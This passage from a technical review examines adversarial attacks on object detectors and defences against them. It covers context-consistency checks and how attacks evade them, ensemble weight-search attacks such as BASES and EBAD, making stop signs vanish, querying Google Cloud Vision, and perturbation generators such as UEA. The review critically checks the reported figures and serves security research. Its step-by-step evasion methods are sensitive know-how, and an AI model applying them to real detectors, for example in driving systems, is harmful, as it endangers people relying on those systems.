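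SCEME connects all of Faster R-CNN's proposals to one another and to a node for the whole scene. A small network passes information between them and learns how much each proposal should take from the others. It produces a context profile for each proposal, a list of numbers that describes what the region looks like and how it relates to its surroundings.

To model which profiles are normal for each class, Li and colleagues train one auto-encoder per class, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The auto-encoder for speed limit signs is trained only on the profiles of regions that the detector labels as speed limit signs in clean images, so it reconstructs those well. It reconstructs the profile of a stop sign at a crossing poorly, and an error above a set threshold raises the alarm. Another auto-encoder covers the background class, to catch objects that an attacker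 has hidden.

Li and colleagues report a ROC-AUC above 0.95 in most cases on VOC and COCO. ROC-AUC is the probability that the defence gives a random attacked region a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But their attacks perturb only one object or background region at a time, so the defence can still use the rest of the scene as evidence. An attack with helper objects changes that evidence too.

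SCEME works only with Faster R-CNN because it uses features from inside that detector. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that needs only the detector's output. The defence divides the image into a grid and represents each detected object as an artificial word that combines the object's class and grid cell. Together, these words form a sentence that represents the whole image.

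Yin and colleagues then train a version of the language model BERT on these sentences. To check an image, they hide one word at a time and have the model predict it from the others. If an attack makes the detector label a bus as a boat in a scene with two traffic lights, the model is unlikely to predict "boat". A low score for the whole sentence marks the image as adversarial. The model can learn from a dataset's correct labels, so a defender can switch to another detector without retraining the language model.

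This flexibility somewhat reduces accuracy. Yin and colleagues report a ROC-AUC above 0.72 in most cases and describe the method as only 5% worse than SCEME. Both statements can hold only if many scores are well above 0.72, since 0.72 is about 24% below 0.95.

An attacker who knows about a context check can include it in the attack. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, did this against SCEME. They couldn't simply add the auto-encoders' errors to the detector's loss, because the predicted class determines which auto-encoder applies and no gradient passes between the two systems. They therefore split the attack into three steps:

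1. They perturb the image until the detector reports the false class.
2. They leave the image alone and adjust the context profiles until the auto-encoders accept them.
3. They perturb the image further so that it produces both the false class and the adjusted profiles.

In most cases, the attack fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and got past the check more than 80% of the time. The main version needs the weights of both the detector and the defence. If the attacker knows only how the defence works, Yin and colleagues train a substitute for the defence and attack that instead.

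### One attempt against a context check

The zero-query paper by Cai and colleagues considers a harder case, in which the attacker doesn't have the victim detector's weights, gets no feedback, and can submit only one image. The detector also has a context check.

This check is much simpler than SCEME and uses only the co-occurrence graph. It accepts a list of detected objects if every pair of classes on it has appeared together in at least one training image, though a defender can require more than one. In the paper's example, a scene contains a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. If the attacker changes only the crosswalk to a boat, the check raises an alarm because boats and stop signs never appear together. If the attacker also changes the stop sign to water, the list becomes "person, boat, water", which passes.

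The check considers only pairs of classes, so three classes can pass even if no training image contains all three. It also can't detect missing objects, because deleting an object from an acceptable list always leaves an acceptable list. A vanishing attack on a clean image therefore always passes. A mislabelling attack can also benefit when the detector misses objects. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker tries to turn a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person into boats. The detector reports the dog and the sofa as boats but misses the cat and the person, and the attack counts as a success.

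An attacker with only one attempt has to choose labels for all the objects at once, rather than start with the victim object and add helpers later. Some label changes are easier to cause than others, so Cai and colleagues measure in advance how often each one works and store the results in a perturbation success probability matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the share of objects of class i that a given attack can turn into class j, for a given surrogate and budget.

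The attacker uses the matrix as follows:

1. They choose the victim object's target label, for example "bicycle" for a sofa.
2. They list all the classes that appear together with bicycles in the training images.
3. For every other object, they pick the class from this list with the highest entry in that object's row.
4. They compute one perturbation for the complete plan and submit the image.

Suppose the scene also has a chair, and the surrogate can turn chairs into people 70% of the time and into cars 40% of the time. If both classes appear with bicycles, the attacker chooses "person". In one example from the paper, the attacker turned a sofa into a bicycle and a chair into a person, and left a television unchanged. The perturbation, generated on Faster R-CNN, fooled RetinaNet at a budget of 10. In the few-query attack on the same image, the attacker tried to turn both the sofa and the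 chair into bicycles, but failed because RetinaNet stopped detecting the sofa.

The procedure as written can produce a plan that fails the check, because it compares each helper label with the target but not with the other helpers. For example, buses and birds might both appear with people but never with each other. If the target is "person", the attacker could then turn one helper into a bus and another into a bird, and the check would reject the result. Comparing each new label with all the labels already in the plan would fix this.

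The matrix also takes many measurements to build. VOC has 380 possible changes from one class to another and COCO has 6,320, and the attacker has to measure all of them again for each surrogate and budget. But the attacker doesn't have to query the victim before the attack.

### What one attempt achieves

Cai and colleagues took 500 images with two to six objects from each dataset. Each attack ran for up to 50 PGD steps of size 2 on a single surrogate. An attack counted as a success only if the victim object got the target label and the full list of detected objects passed the context check.

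They compared the zero-query attack with two others. The context-agnostic attack also has one attempt but chooses the false labels at random. The few-query attack is a version of the earlier context-aware attack, with helpers drawn at random from the classes that appear with the target. These are the success rates on VOC at a budget of 20, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate:

| Attack | Attempts | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
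|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-agnostic | 1 | 35.2 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 27.6 |
| Zero-query without the matrix | 1 | 87.4 | 39.6 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Zero-query with the matrix | 1 | 88.2 | 44.0 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
| Few-query | 1 | 61.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 35.8 |
| Few-query | Up to 3 | 77.6 | 43.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| Few-query | Up to 4 | 86.4 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 55.4 |
| Few-query | Up to 6 | 93.0 | 56.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 |

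Choosing labels by context raises the average success rate across the three black-box victims from 27.6% to 47.0%. The matrix adds another 2.6 points, a small gain for the amount of preparation it requires.

Context adds 19 points here, compared with 2.5 in the earlier paper, at least partly because the success rule is different. An attack now fails if the false scene is implausible, even when the detector reports the label the attacker wanted. On the surrogate, where the attacker can follow the exact gradient, random labels succeed on only 35.2% of images, compared with 87.4% for consistent ones. Most of this difference probably comes from the check. Together, the two papers suggest that a plausible scene mainly helps an attacker get past a context check and does much less to fool the detector itself. To confirm this, Cai and colleagues would have to report how often each attack produced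 the target label before the check.

The check is also not very strict. The few-query attack's first attempt aims to change only the victim object, yet it succeeds on 61.2% of images on the surrogate. In those images, the target label happened to be compatible with the other objects the detector reported. The target was given in this experiment, and an attacker who could pick a common one would probably succeed more often.

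With one attempt, the zero-query attack, which uses the matrix, beats the few-query attack with up to three attempts on all three black-box victims, but loses to it with up to four. The advantage is smaller at a budget of 10, where the zero-query attack averages 26.3%, compared with 24.4% for the few-query attack with up to two attempts and 30.3% with up to three.

The results are weaker on COCO. In Cai and colleagues' own figures, the version with the matrix beats three few-query attempts in only one of 15 comparisons across five budgets and three victims. This mostly contradicts their claim that the attack again outperforms up to three attempts in the black-box setting. Context also helps less. At a budget of 20, it raises the average from 22.0% to 29.2%, and adding the matrix raises it to 31.3%.

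The choice of surrogate matters more than the matrix. When Cai and colleagues computed the attack on Libra R-CNN instead of Faster R-CNN, its success rate fell from 44.0% to 27.2% against RetinaNet and from 53.4% to 37.6% against FoveaBox. The matrix describes the surrogate's weaknesses, so it can't make up for a surrogate that differs too much from the victim.

All these tests assume that the attacker and the defender use the same classes and the same co-occurrence graph. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice. A defender with different training images may reject pairs of classes that the attacker considers normal. A defender that also checks sizes and positions may reject a scene even if its labels normally occur together. Cai and colleagues did not test their attack against SCEME or the language-model defence.

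### The JPEG test

The zero-query paper also tests a defence that has nothing to do with context. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, so a defender can compress each image before detection in the hope of removing the perturbation. At a quality setting of 95, which is very light compression, these are the success rates of the attack with the matrix on VOC:

| Victim | Budget 20, no JPEG | Budget 20, JPEG | Budget 10, no JPEG | Budget 10, JPEG |
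|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 44.0 | 36.4 | 23.2 | 15.6 |
| Libra R-CNN | 51.4 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| FoveaBox | 53.4 | 44.2 | 28.2 | 21.4 |

Cai and colleagues call the attack resilient. That is fair at a budget of 20, where the attack keeps more than 80% of its successes. At a budget of 10, it loses about a third of them on average and nearly half against Libra R-CNN. Stronger compression might prevent more of the successes, but it would also make objects in clean images harder to detect.

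They also say that the zero-query attack still outperforms up to five attempts of the few-query attack after compression. Their results don't support this for black-box victims. Four attempts of the few-query attack beat it on every such victim at every budget, and three are enough at a budget of 20. The claim comes closest to holding on the surrogate at a budget of 30, where the zero-query attack succeeds on 92.8% of images and the few-query attack needs six attempts to overtake it.

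### Is one planned attempt better than several?

The 2023 ensemble paper by Cai and colleagues says that the zero-query attack does worse than the few-query attack with three to five queries. But its own tables seem to show the opposite. On VOC at a budget of 20, they list these success rates:

| Attack | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware attack with several attempts | 35.2 | 38.4 | 51.6 |
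| Zero-query attack with one attempt | 44.0 | 51.4 | 53.4 |

The different success rules can't explain the zero-query attack's higher success rates. The context-aware attack only has to produce the target label, whereas the zero-query attack also has to pass the context check. Removing that check could only raise the zero-query attack's rates and widen the gap.

The statement makes sense if it refers to the experiments in the zero-query paper. There, the labels "3" to "5" give the number of earlier queries an attempt builds on, so they mean four to six attempts in total. With that many attempts, the few-query attack beats the zero-query attack on all three victims. This is the fair comparison because both attacks used the same surrogate, images and success rule.

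But the few-query attack in that paper is much stronger than the original. With up to six attempts, it succeeds against RetinaNet on 56.6% of images, even under the stricter rule, compared with 35.2% for the original. One likely reason is that the later version uses its whole budget to fool a single surrogate, Faster R-CNN, and succeeds there on 93.0% of images. The original also has to fool YOLOv3, whose loss is much larger, and it fools Faster R-CNN on only 78.6% of images. A perturbation that works less well on Faster R-CNN may also transfer less well to detectors that resemble it.

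Another possible reason is that the zero-query paper assigns the target label to every object that overlaps the victim object with an IoU of at least 0.3. Cai and colleagues introduced this rule because conflicting labels in the same place lowered the success rate. The image samples may also differ.

The context-aware attack's lower rates are therefore not evidence that one attempt works better than six. Under equal conditions on VOC at a budget of 20, one well-planned attempt works about as well as three attempts with random helpers, so an attacker who can safely make four or more attempts would do better with random helpers.

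## What is gained by adjusting the ensemble to the victim?

The context-aware attack uses the victim detector's output only to decide when to stop. An attacker can also use each output to choose the next perturbation. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduces BASES, a method that does this with very few queries. BASES keeps the goal of the attack fixed and changes the weight given to each surrogate.

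### Searching weights instead of pixels

Like the context-aware attack, BASES uses PGD to lower a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

L = w₁ · L₁ + w₂ · L₂ + … + w_N · L_N

For a given image and goal, the weights determine the perturbation, so the attacker can search for good weights instead of good pixel values. With five surrogates, that means adjusting five numbers instead of the 1.8 million values of a 1,000 by 600 image.

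The search works as follows:

1. The attacker gives every surrogate the same weight, computes a perturbation and submits the image.
2. If the attack fails, they pick one surrogate and compute two new perturbations, one with its weight slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered.
3. They submit both images and keep the weights that bring the victim closer to the goal.
4. They do the same with the next surrogate, and continue until an image works or the queries run out.

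Suppose Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 start with weights of 0.5 each, and the attacker tries both raising and lowering Faster R-CNN's weight by 0.05. After rescaling to add up to 1, the weights for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 are 0.524 and 0.476 in the first case, and 0.474 and 0.526 in the second. The attacker makes an image with each pair. If the victim detects a stop sign with a confidence of 0.62 in the first image and 0.71 in the second, an attacker who wants to hide the sign keeps the first pair.

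Cai and colleagues developed the method on image classifiers, using 20 surrogates. When they tried to make the classifier VGG-19 report a chosen false class, equal weights succeeded on 54% of images, and the search raised this to 96% within 50 queries. Adjusting the weights with the victim's exact gradient did no better than using queries.

Searching over pixels was much less efficient than searching over ensemble weights, even from the same starting point. Against the classifier DenseNet-121, an attack with equal weights succeeded on 75.5% of images. Cai and colleagues then attacked the remaining images with a method that changes random squares of pixels and keeps the changes that help. With up to 500 queries per image, this method raised the total to 83.8%. The weight search reached 99.4% with an average of 1.8 queries.

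### Making stop signs vanish

Cai and colleagues also tested BASES on detectors, with a vanishing attack on 100 photos of stop signs. They used a budget of 16 and allowed up to 50 queries per image. The surrogates were Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FreeAnchor, DETR and CenterNet, added in that order. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries:

| Surrogates | RetinaNet | RepPoints | Deformable DETR |
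|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81%, 8.5 queries | 86%, 8.0 queries | 74%, 8.5 queries |
| 3 | 100%, 3.9 queries | 99%, 2.8 queries | 95%, 5.4 queries |
| 4 | 100%, 2.2 queries | 98%, 2.2 queries | 97%, 2.1 queries |
| 5 | 100%, 2.0 queries | 99%, 2.1 queries | 99%, 2.1 queries |

With two surrogates, the first image fooled RetinaNet in only 27% of cases, so the search tripled the success rate.

Making a detector miss a stop sign is much easier than making it report the sign as a chosen other object. Any change that lowers the sign's score will hide it, but different detectors may need different changes to report the same false class. Classifiers show a similar gap. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier transfer attack that caused some error in up to 87.9% of cases but produced a chosen label in at most about 20%.

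A vanishing attack also gives the attacker better feedback. The victim's output includes the stop sign and its confidence score until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can see every small improvement. If the goal is to make the victim label a bird as a table, "table" may not appear in the output until the attack has nearly worked.

The test was also fairly easy. It covered one class of object and used photos from COCO's 2014 validation set, while the detectors were trained on the 2017 training set. COCO's 2017 edition moved most of the 2014 validation images into the training set, so the surrogates and victims had probably all been trained on most of the test photos.

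### Balancing losses of different sizes

The 2023 ensemble paper by Cai and colleagues applies the weight search to mislabelling. Their attack, EBAD, first corrects for the nearly 60-fold difference between the losses of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

The correction follows from one requirement, that every surrogate's weighted loss should start at the same value c:

α_i · L_i = c, so α_i = c / L_i

If c is the average of the losses, the weighted sum stays as large as the unweighted one. This gives the formula in the paper:

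α_i = ( L₁ + … + L_N ) / ( N · L_i )

Suppose YOLOv3's loss is 60 and Faster R-CNN's is 1. The sum is 61, so YOLOv3 gets a weight of 61 / (2 × 60) = 0.508 and Faster R-CNN gets 61 / (2 × 1) = 30.5. Both weighted losses are then 30.5. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so only the ratio of the weights matters, which here is 1 to 60.

Dividing each loss by its starting value also makes a 1% reduction in any surrogate's loss count equally at the start. The surrogates' gradients can still differ in size, because a large loss can change slowly and a small one quickly. The attacker can compute the weights for each image without querying the victim.

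EBAD then runs the same cyclic search as BASES. It raises and lowers one weight at a time and keeps the value that gives the lowest victim loss.

### What each step contributes

Cai and colleagues tested both steps separately on the two surrogates and five victims from the earlier comparison (RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR). They used 500 images per dataset and allowed five queries, apparently not counting the first image. These are the success rates at a budget of 10. The first three columns are for VOC:

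| Version | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Average of five victims, VOC | Average of five victims, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 27.9 | 91.5 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| Search only | 61.4 | 99.4 | 24.2 | 15.0 |
| Balancing only | 71.1 | 85.7 | 27.9 | 16.0 |
| Both steps | 86.0 | 96.9 | 48.7 | 30.6 |
| Context-aware attack | 55.8 | 75.6 | 27.2 | 15.5 |

Balancing lowers the score on YOLOv3 by about 6 points but raises it by 43 on Faster R-CNN, and it nearly triples the average across the victims. The search-only version, which is equivalent to BASES, does slightly worse than balancing, presumably because a few small adjustments can't make up for a 60-fold difference. The two steps work best together, since balancing provides a reasonable starting point, which the search can then adapt to the victim.

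With balancing alone, a single image succeeds about as often as the context-aware attack does with several attempts. The two also stay close at larger budgets, where balancing averages 43.0% compared with 43.2% for the context-aware attack at a budget of 20, and 48.0% compared with 49.4% at 30. But the results differ between victims. At a budget of 10, balancing does better on RetinaNet and Libra R-CNN but worse on the other three, including DETR, where it succeeds on 12.2% of images compared with 20.2% for the context-aware attack.

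The search's contribution is harder to interpret because the search also gives the attacker more attempts. Cai and colleagues report no control that changes the weights at random without using the victim's outputs. Their results on the surrogates suggest that such a control matters. After balancing, the search raises success on both surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, by more than 10 points, even though it is meant to fool the victim. Shifting weight between the surrogates should help one at the expense of the other, so extra attempts or extra PGD steps probably account for some of the gain.

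Nguyen and colleagues reran EBAD on COCO and found no benefit from more queries. Faster R-CNN lost 22.6% of its mAP with ten queries and 23.6% with one. But their test is weak evidence about the weight search, because Faster R-CNN was one of the surrogates and mAP is a poor measure of whether one chosen object has a new label. They also count white-box iterations as queries and attribute the result to PGD, which produced smaller perturbations after several rounds.

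### What the victim has to reveal

Cai and colleagues choose the ensemble's weights using the victim's loss against the false labelling. They could compute this loss because they had the victims' model weights, but an ordinary detection service returns neither the loss nor the raw candidates needed to calculate it.

If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can use those instead, as BASES did with the stop signs. This works less well for mislabelling, because the service usually leaves out boxes below its confidence threshold. If "table" scores 0.05 with one set of weights and 0.20 with another, the second is better, but with a threshold of 0.5 neither score appears in the output. The attacker could still look for a falling "bird" score, but the detector might be shifting towards a label other than "table".

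EBAD's 48.7% therefore comes from an attacker with richer feedback than the context-aware attack requires, which is only boxes and labels. The search is also short. Each adjustment takes two queries, one for the higher weight and one for the lower, so if every image counts as a query, five queries allow only two complete adjustments. Even so, Cai and colleagues saw the largest improvement in the first two steps and very little towards the tenth.

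BASES suggests a workaround for victims that return no scores. The attacker runs the search on another model as a stand-in victim, saves every image the search produces, and submits these images to the real victim one at a time until one works. On classifiers, this fooled five of six victims almost every time. Against the sixth, a vision transformer, it raised the success rate from 18% to 63%. An attacker could do the same with detectors, but neither paper tests this.

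### How many surrogates, and which ones?

Cai and colleagues also ran EBAD with one to five surrogates, again on VOC with a budget of 10 and five queries. They added the surrogates in a fixed order:

| Surrogates | Average of five victims | DETR alone | YOLOv3 (surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 28.7 | 10.6 | – |
| Plus YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 29.0 | 96.9 |
| Plus FCOS | 57.4 | 38.0 | 96.1 |
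| Plus Grid R-CNN | 66.3 | 49.6 | 94.7 |
| Plus SSD | 67.7 | 53.2 | 91.8 |

A single surrogate leaves nothing to search, because changing its weight doesn't change the sign of the gradient. Yet Faster R-CNN alone reaches 28.7%, slightly more than the 27.9% of the balanced pair without a search. With YOLOv3 added at equal weight, the attack reaches only 9.8%. In this experiment, a second surrogate therefore helps only once the attacker starts to query the victim, mainly because it gives the attacker weights to adjust. This doesn't fit well with the paper's explanation that an image that fools several surrogates is more likely to fool an unseen detector.

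A larger ensemble also has to share the same perturbation budget among more surrogates, which may be why success on YOLOv3 falls as surrogates are added. The fifth surrogate, SSD, adds only 1.4 points on average. Four surrogates may be enough, or SSD may be a poor choice, but the results can't distinguish between these explanations because the surrogates were always added in the same order.

Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence that a more varied ensemble transfers better. They prepared images with two sets of surrogates, using RetinaNet as the victim, and then tested the images on other detectors without adjusting anything. Images made with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 lowered DETR's mAP by 16.6%. Adding FCOS and SSD to the surrogates increased the drop to 25.5%, compared with 5.5% for random noise. The larger set did more damage to every unseen detector.

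DETR is the hardest of EBAD's five victims to attack with every ensemble. To test whether a more similar surrogate would help, Cai and colleagues replaced YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR, a faster-training relative of DETR. At a budget of 20, this raised the success rate against DETR from 48.0% to 56.0%, still well below the rates against the other victims. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, ensemble attacks on classifiers also give less consistent results when the victim is a transformer.

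A larger ensemble can make an attack weaker. *AdROD* (2026) describes a defence for driving systems in which one network generates the weights of several different detectors. An attacker who knew about the defence did worse with a patch trained on ten generated detectors than with one trained on two, probably because a single patch had to hide the object from all ten at once.

### One image for two kinds of network

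Some systems run a detector alongside a segmentation network, which could let one catch the other's mistakes. Cai and colleagues tested whether a single perturbation can fool both. They attacked RetinaNet and the segmentation network PSPNet on 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

Perturbations generated with detectors alone had little effect on PSPNet, and those generated with segmentation networks alone had almost none on RetinaNet. An ensemble with two surrogates of each kind fooled both. At a perturbation budget of 10, the attack succeeded on 60% to 70% of images against RetinaNet, and PSPNet assigned the false class to a similar share of the targeted pixels. At a budget of 20, both rates exceeded 80%. In one example, both networks classified a car as a traffic light, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the attack.

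This PSPNet had the same ResNet-50 backbone as the segmentation surrogates, which probably made it an easier target. In a separate test with five segmentation surrogates and 20 queries, the attack changed 92.9% of the targeted pixels in PSPNet with ResNet-50, 69.1% with ResNet-101 and 30.2% with the much smaller MobileNetV2. Queries can therefore improve a poorly matched ensemble, but they don't fully make up for the mismatch.

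### The cost of a larger ensemble

The attacker has to run every surrogate forwards and backwards in each PGD round, which takes time and memory. EBAD still takes only about half a second per query with two surrogates and one second with five, on a single graphics card. BASES needed 18 seconds per query with 20 classifiers on an older card.

An attacker can save memory and time by using only some of the surrogates in each round. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) tested this on classifiers. Using two of four surrogates at a time reduced memory use from 18.4 to 11.2 gigabytes and time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes, while the average success rate fell only from 45.2% to 44.4%.

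### Adjusting the weights without queries

A printed patch can't change after every answer from the victim, so the attacker has to settle on the weights beforehand. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, adjust them while training the patch, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. After each round, they apply this rule and rescale the weights:

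α_m ← α_m − η · ∂L_total / ∂α_m

If the total is the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses, its derivative with respect to surrogate m's weight is that surrogate's loss. Suppose two surrogates have weights of 0.5 and losses of 3 and 1, and the step size η is 0.1. Their weights become 0.2 and 0.4, or 0.33 and 0.67 after rescaling. The rule keeps a surrogate with a naturally large loss from dominating. But a loss can also be large because the patch isn't working on that surrogate yet, and the rule then reduces the weight of the surrogate on which the patch most needs to improve. EBAD's balancing avoids this problem because it uses the losses from before the attack.

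In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the adjustment lowered the detectors' mAP by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Adding SSD as a third surrogate lowered SSD's own mAP from 32.1 to 30.7, whereas a patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD lowered it to 21.0. Training on all three surrogates therefore seems to have optimized the patch very little against SSD. These results don't contradict EBAD's, because EBAD's surrogates had much more unequal losses and it also used queries to adjust the weights further.

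### Are the victims really unknown?

Even in the tests on VOC, EBAD's surrogates and victims had all been trained on the same COCO images and classes. The developer of a private detector may have used different images, classes and rules for drawing boxes.

The class list matters most for mislabelling, because the attacker can only aim for a label the victim can output. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that black-box attacks of this kind generally assume a fixed set of possible outputs. EBAD's surrogates all share the victim's 80 classes, so the attacker can always express the goal in their losses.

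It isn't clear how much the shared images help. DAG's perturbations still transferred between two detectors with no training images in common, but those detectors had the same backbone. To separate the effect of shared images from that of a shared backbone, researchers would have to keep the surrogates fixed and attack two victims with the same architecture, one trained on COCO and the other on a different collection.

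The closest thing to a test on a private system is an experiment with BASES on Google Cloud Vision, an online service whose models and training data the attackers didn't know. With 20 surrogate classifiers and a budget of 12, Cai and colleagues changed the service's top label on 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries. The attack on image labels was untargeted, so any new top label counted as a success. They also show examples of successful attacks on the service's object detector but report no success rate for it.

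## How do trained perturbation generators work?

EBAD runs PGD from scratch for every image and every query. An attacker can also do the optimisation in advance by training a perturbation generator, a neural network that takes an image and outputs a perturbed copy in one forward pass. Once trained, it can perturb a new image in as little as a hundredth of a second, and the attacker doesn't have to query the victim.

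Training still requires gradients, so the attacker needs the weights of at least one surrogate, which can be a detector or an image classifier.

### Optimising weights instead of pixels

PGD looks for the best perturbation δ for one image x. An attacker who trains a generator G looks for the network weights θ that give the lowest average loss over a whole training set:

PGD: minimise L( x + δ ) over δ, for one image

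Generator: minimise E[ L( G(x; θ) ) ] over θ, for many images

In each training round, the generator perturbs a batch of images, and a backward pass through the surrogate gives the gradient at each pixel, as in PGD. The backward pass then continues into the generator and shows how the loss depends on its weights:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂θ

Suppose the loss falls by 0.02 when one pixel value in the perturbed image x′ rises by 1, and that pixel value rises by 3 when one of the generator's weights rises by 0.1. Raising the weight by 0.1 then lowers the loss by 0.06 through this pixel. The backward pass adds up such effects over all pixels and all images in the batch. Training then updates the generator's weights but not the surrogate's.

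Unlike a universal perturbation, a generator's output depends on the image, so it can concentrate the perturbation on the objects.

### UEA: attacking classes and features

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, trained a generator against Faster R-CNN. They call their attack Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA). It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks with opposing goals. The generator compresses the image and expands it again into a perturbed copy. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image is clean. The generator's full loss has four terms:

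L = L_GAN + 0.05 · L_similarity + L_class + L_feature

The GAN term includes log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the perturbed image is clean. If D rises from 0.2 to 0.7, log(1 − D) falls from −0.22 to −1.20, so a higher D lowers the generator's loss. The similarity term measures the distance between the clean and perturbed images.

The class term is DAG's loss, which UEA applies to proposals with a score of at least 0.7.

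The feature term attacks the backbone, which turns the image into grids of numbers called feature maps. The rest of the detector works from these maps. For each attacked layer m, UEA minimises:

L_feature,m = ‖ A_m ∘ (X_m − R_m) ‖

X is the layer's feature map, and R is a map of random numbers that stays fixed throughout training. Minimising the difference between them replaces useful features with meaningless ones. Wei and colleagues apply this to two layers of VGG-16, with weights of 0.0001 and 0.0002. The weights are probably so small because a feature map contains very many values.

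A is an attention map that gives more weight to objects than to background, and ∘ multiplies each feature difference by its own weight. To compute A, UEA takes the 300 highest-scoring proposals. For each pixel, it adds up the scores of the proposals that cover it and divides the sum by 300. If 120 proposals with an average score of 0.9 cover a pixel on a dog, and 6 with an average score of 0.2 cover a pixel in the sky, the pixels' weights are 0.36 and 0.004, so a feature difference on the dog counts 90 times as much.

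Wei and colleagues trained the generator on the 5,011 training images of VOC 2007, going through them six times. They tested it on the dataset's 4,952 test images, against Faster R-CNN and a detector it had not trained on, SSD300. These are the mAP values:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | SSD300 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 68 | – |
| DAG | 5 | 64 | 9.3 |
| UEA | 5 | 20 | 0.01 |

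UEA matches DAG on the surrogate, does far more damage to SSD300, and is 930 times as fast. DAG is a slow baseline, though. TOG took 1.68 seconds per image in Chow and colleagues' tests, so UEA would be about 170 times as fast as TOG if the hardware were similar.

The training also pays for itself quickly. Six rounds through 5,011 images make about 30,000 passes through the surrogate. At 41 rounds per image, DAG needs that many for only 730 images. (This ignores the time UEA spends on training the generator and discriminator themselves.)

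The visibility of the perturbations is harder to judge. Wei and colleagues set no pixel budget, and the similarity term discourages large changes but doesn't rule them out. They judge UEA's perturbations imperceptible and some of DAG's very obvious, but they base this on a few example images and report no measurements. Chow and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.999 for DAG, which suggests its changes are usually tiny. UEA's larger effect on SSD300 may therefore come partly from a larger perturbation.

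### Why corrupted features can transfer

Faster R-CNN and SSD300 find boxes in different ways, but the versions in this test both use a VGG-16 backbone. As Chow and colleagues point out, an attack that corrupts one backbone's features is likely to affect other detectors with the same backbone. *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) argues more broadly that classification, segmentation and detection all rely on similar deep features, so an attack on those features can work across tasks without using any task's loss.

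Sharing a backbone isn't enough for an attack to transfer. DAG's perturbations also came from a VGG-16 detector, yet SSD300 lost only four points. Wei and colleagues trained a generator without the feature term, which makes it roughly a one-pass version of DAG. It still worked well on Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD300. UEA's speed therefore comes from the generator, and most of its transfer comes from the feature term. PGD with the same feature term might transfer just as well, but they didn't test this.

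"Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection" also claims that UEA can in theory attack a large class of detectors, because most detectors have a backbone. The experiments don't establish this, because the test on SSD300 changes the detection algorithm but keeps the same backbone.

*A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) gives some evidence on how a detector's algorithm and backbone affect transfer. It computed iterative attacks on three detectors and tested them on nine. Perturbations transferred well between detectors of the same type, and those computed on detectors with a ResNet backbone worked against most of the nine. But the three source detectors differed in both algorithm and backbone, so the results don't show which matters more.

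### UEA on video

Fooling a video detector requires perturbing many frames, so speed matters more. Wei and colleagues retrained both detectors on ImageNet VID, a collection of video clips with 30 object classes, and ran them on every frame. UEA reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 43 to 3 and SSD300's from 50 to 6.

SSD300 loses 88% of its mAP on video, compared with 71% on still images. Wei and colleagues report no test with random noise, so some of the loss on video may come from the detector's general weakness on video frames rather than the adversarial pattern.

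UEA's reported time for video is 0.3 seconds, 30 times as long as for still images, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If this is the time per frame, UEA could process only about three frames a second, while most of the clips run at 25 or 30. At the still-image time of 0.01 seconds per frame, it could easily keep up.

Some video detectors analyse only key frames and carry the boxes over to the frames in between. Wei and colleagues expect UEA to fool these detectors too, because they rely on the same kind of image detector, but the team tested UEA only on detectors that analyse every frame.

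### GAMA: a generator trained without a detector

*GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) trains generators against image classifiers and then tests them on detectors. These surrogate classifiers are multi-label, meaning they list all the classes in an image but don't locate them. *GAMA* also uses CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and gives similar embeddings to an image and a text that describes it.

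GAMA's loss compares the surrogate's features for the perturbed image, ẑ, with three other lists of numbers:

- The surrogate term pushes ẑ away from the surrogate's features for the clean image, z.
- The image term pushes ẑ away from CLIP's embedding of the clean image.
- The text term pulls ẑ towards CLIP's embedding of a text that doesn't fit the image, and away from z.

The text term is:

L_text = ( ‖ẑ − t‖² + max( 1 − ‖ẑ − z‖, 0 ) ) / K

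Here t is the text embedding and K is the length of the lists. If the distance between ẑ and z is 0.4, the second part adds 0.6 before the division by K. Once the distance reaches 1, this part is zero and only the pull towards the text remains.

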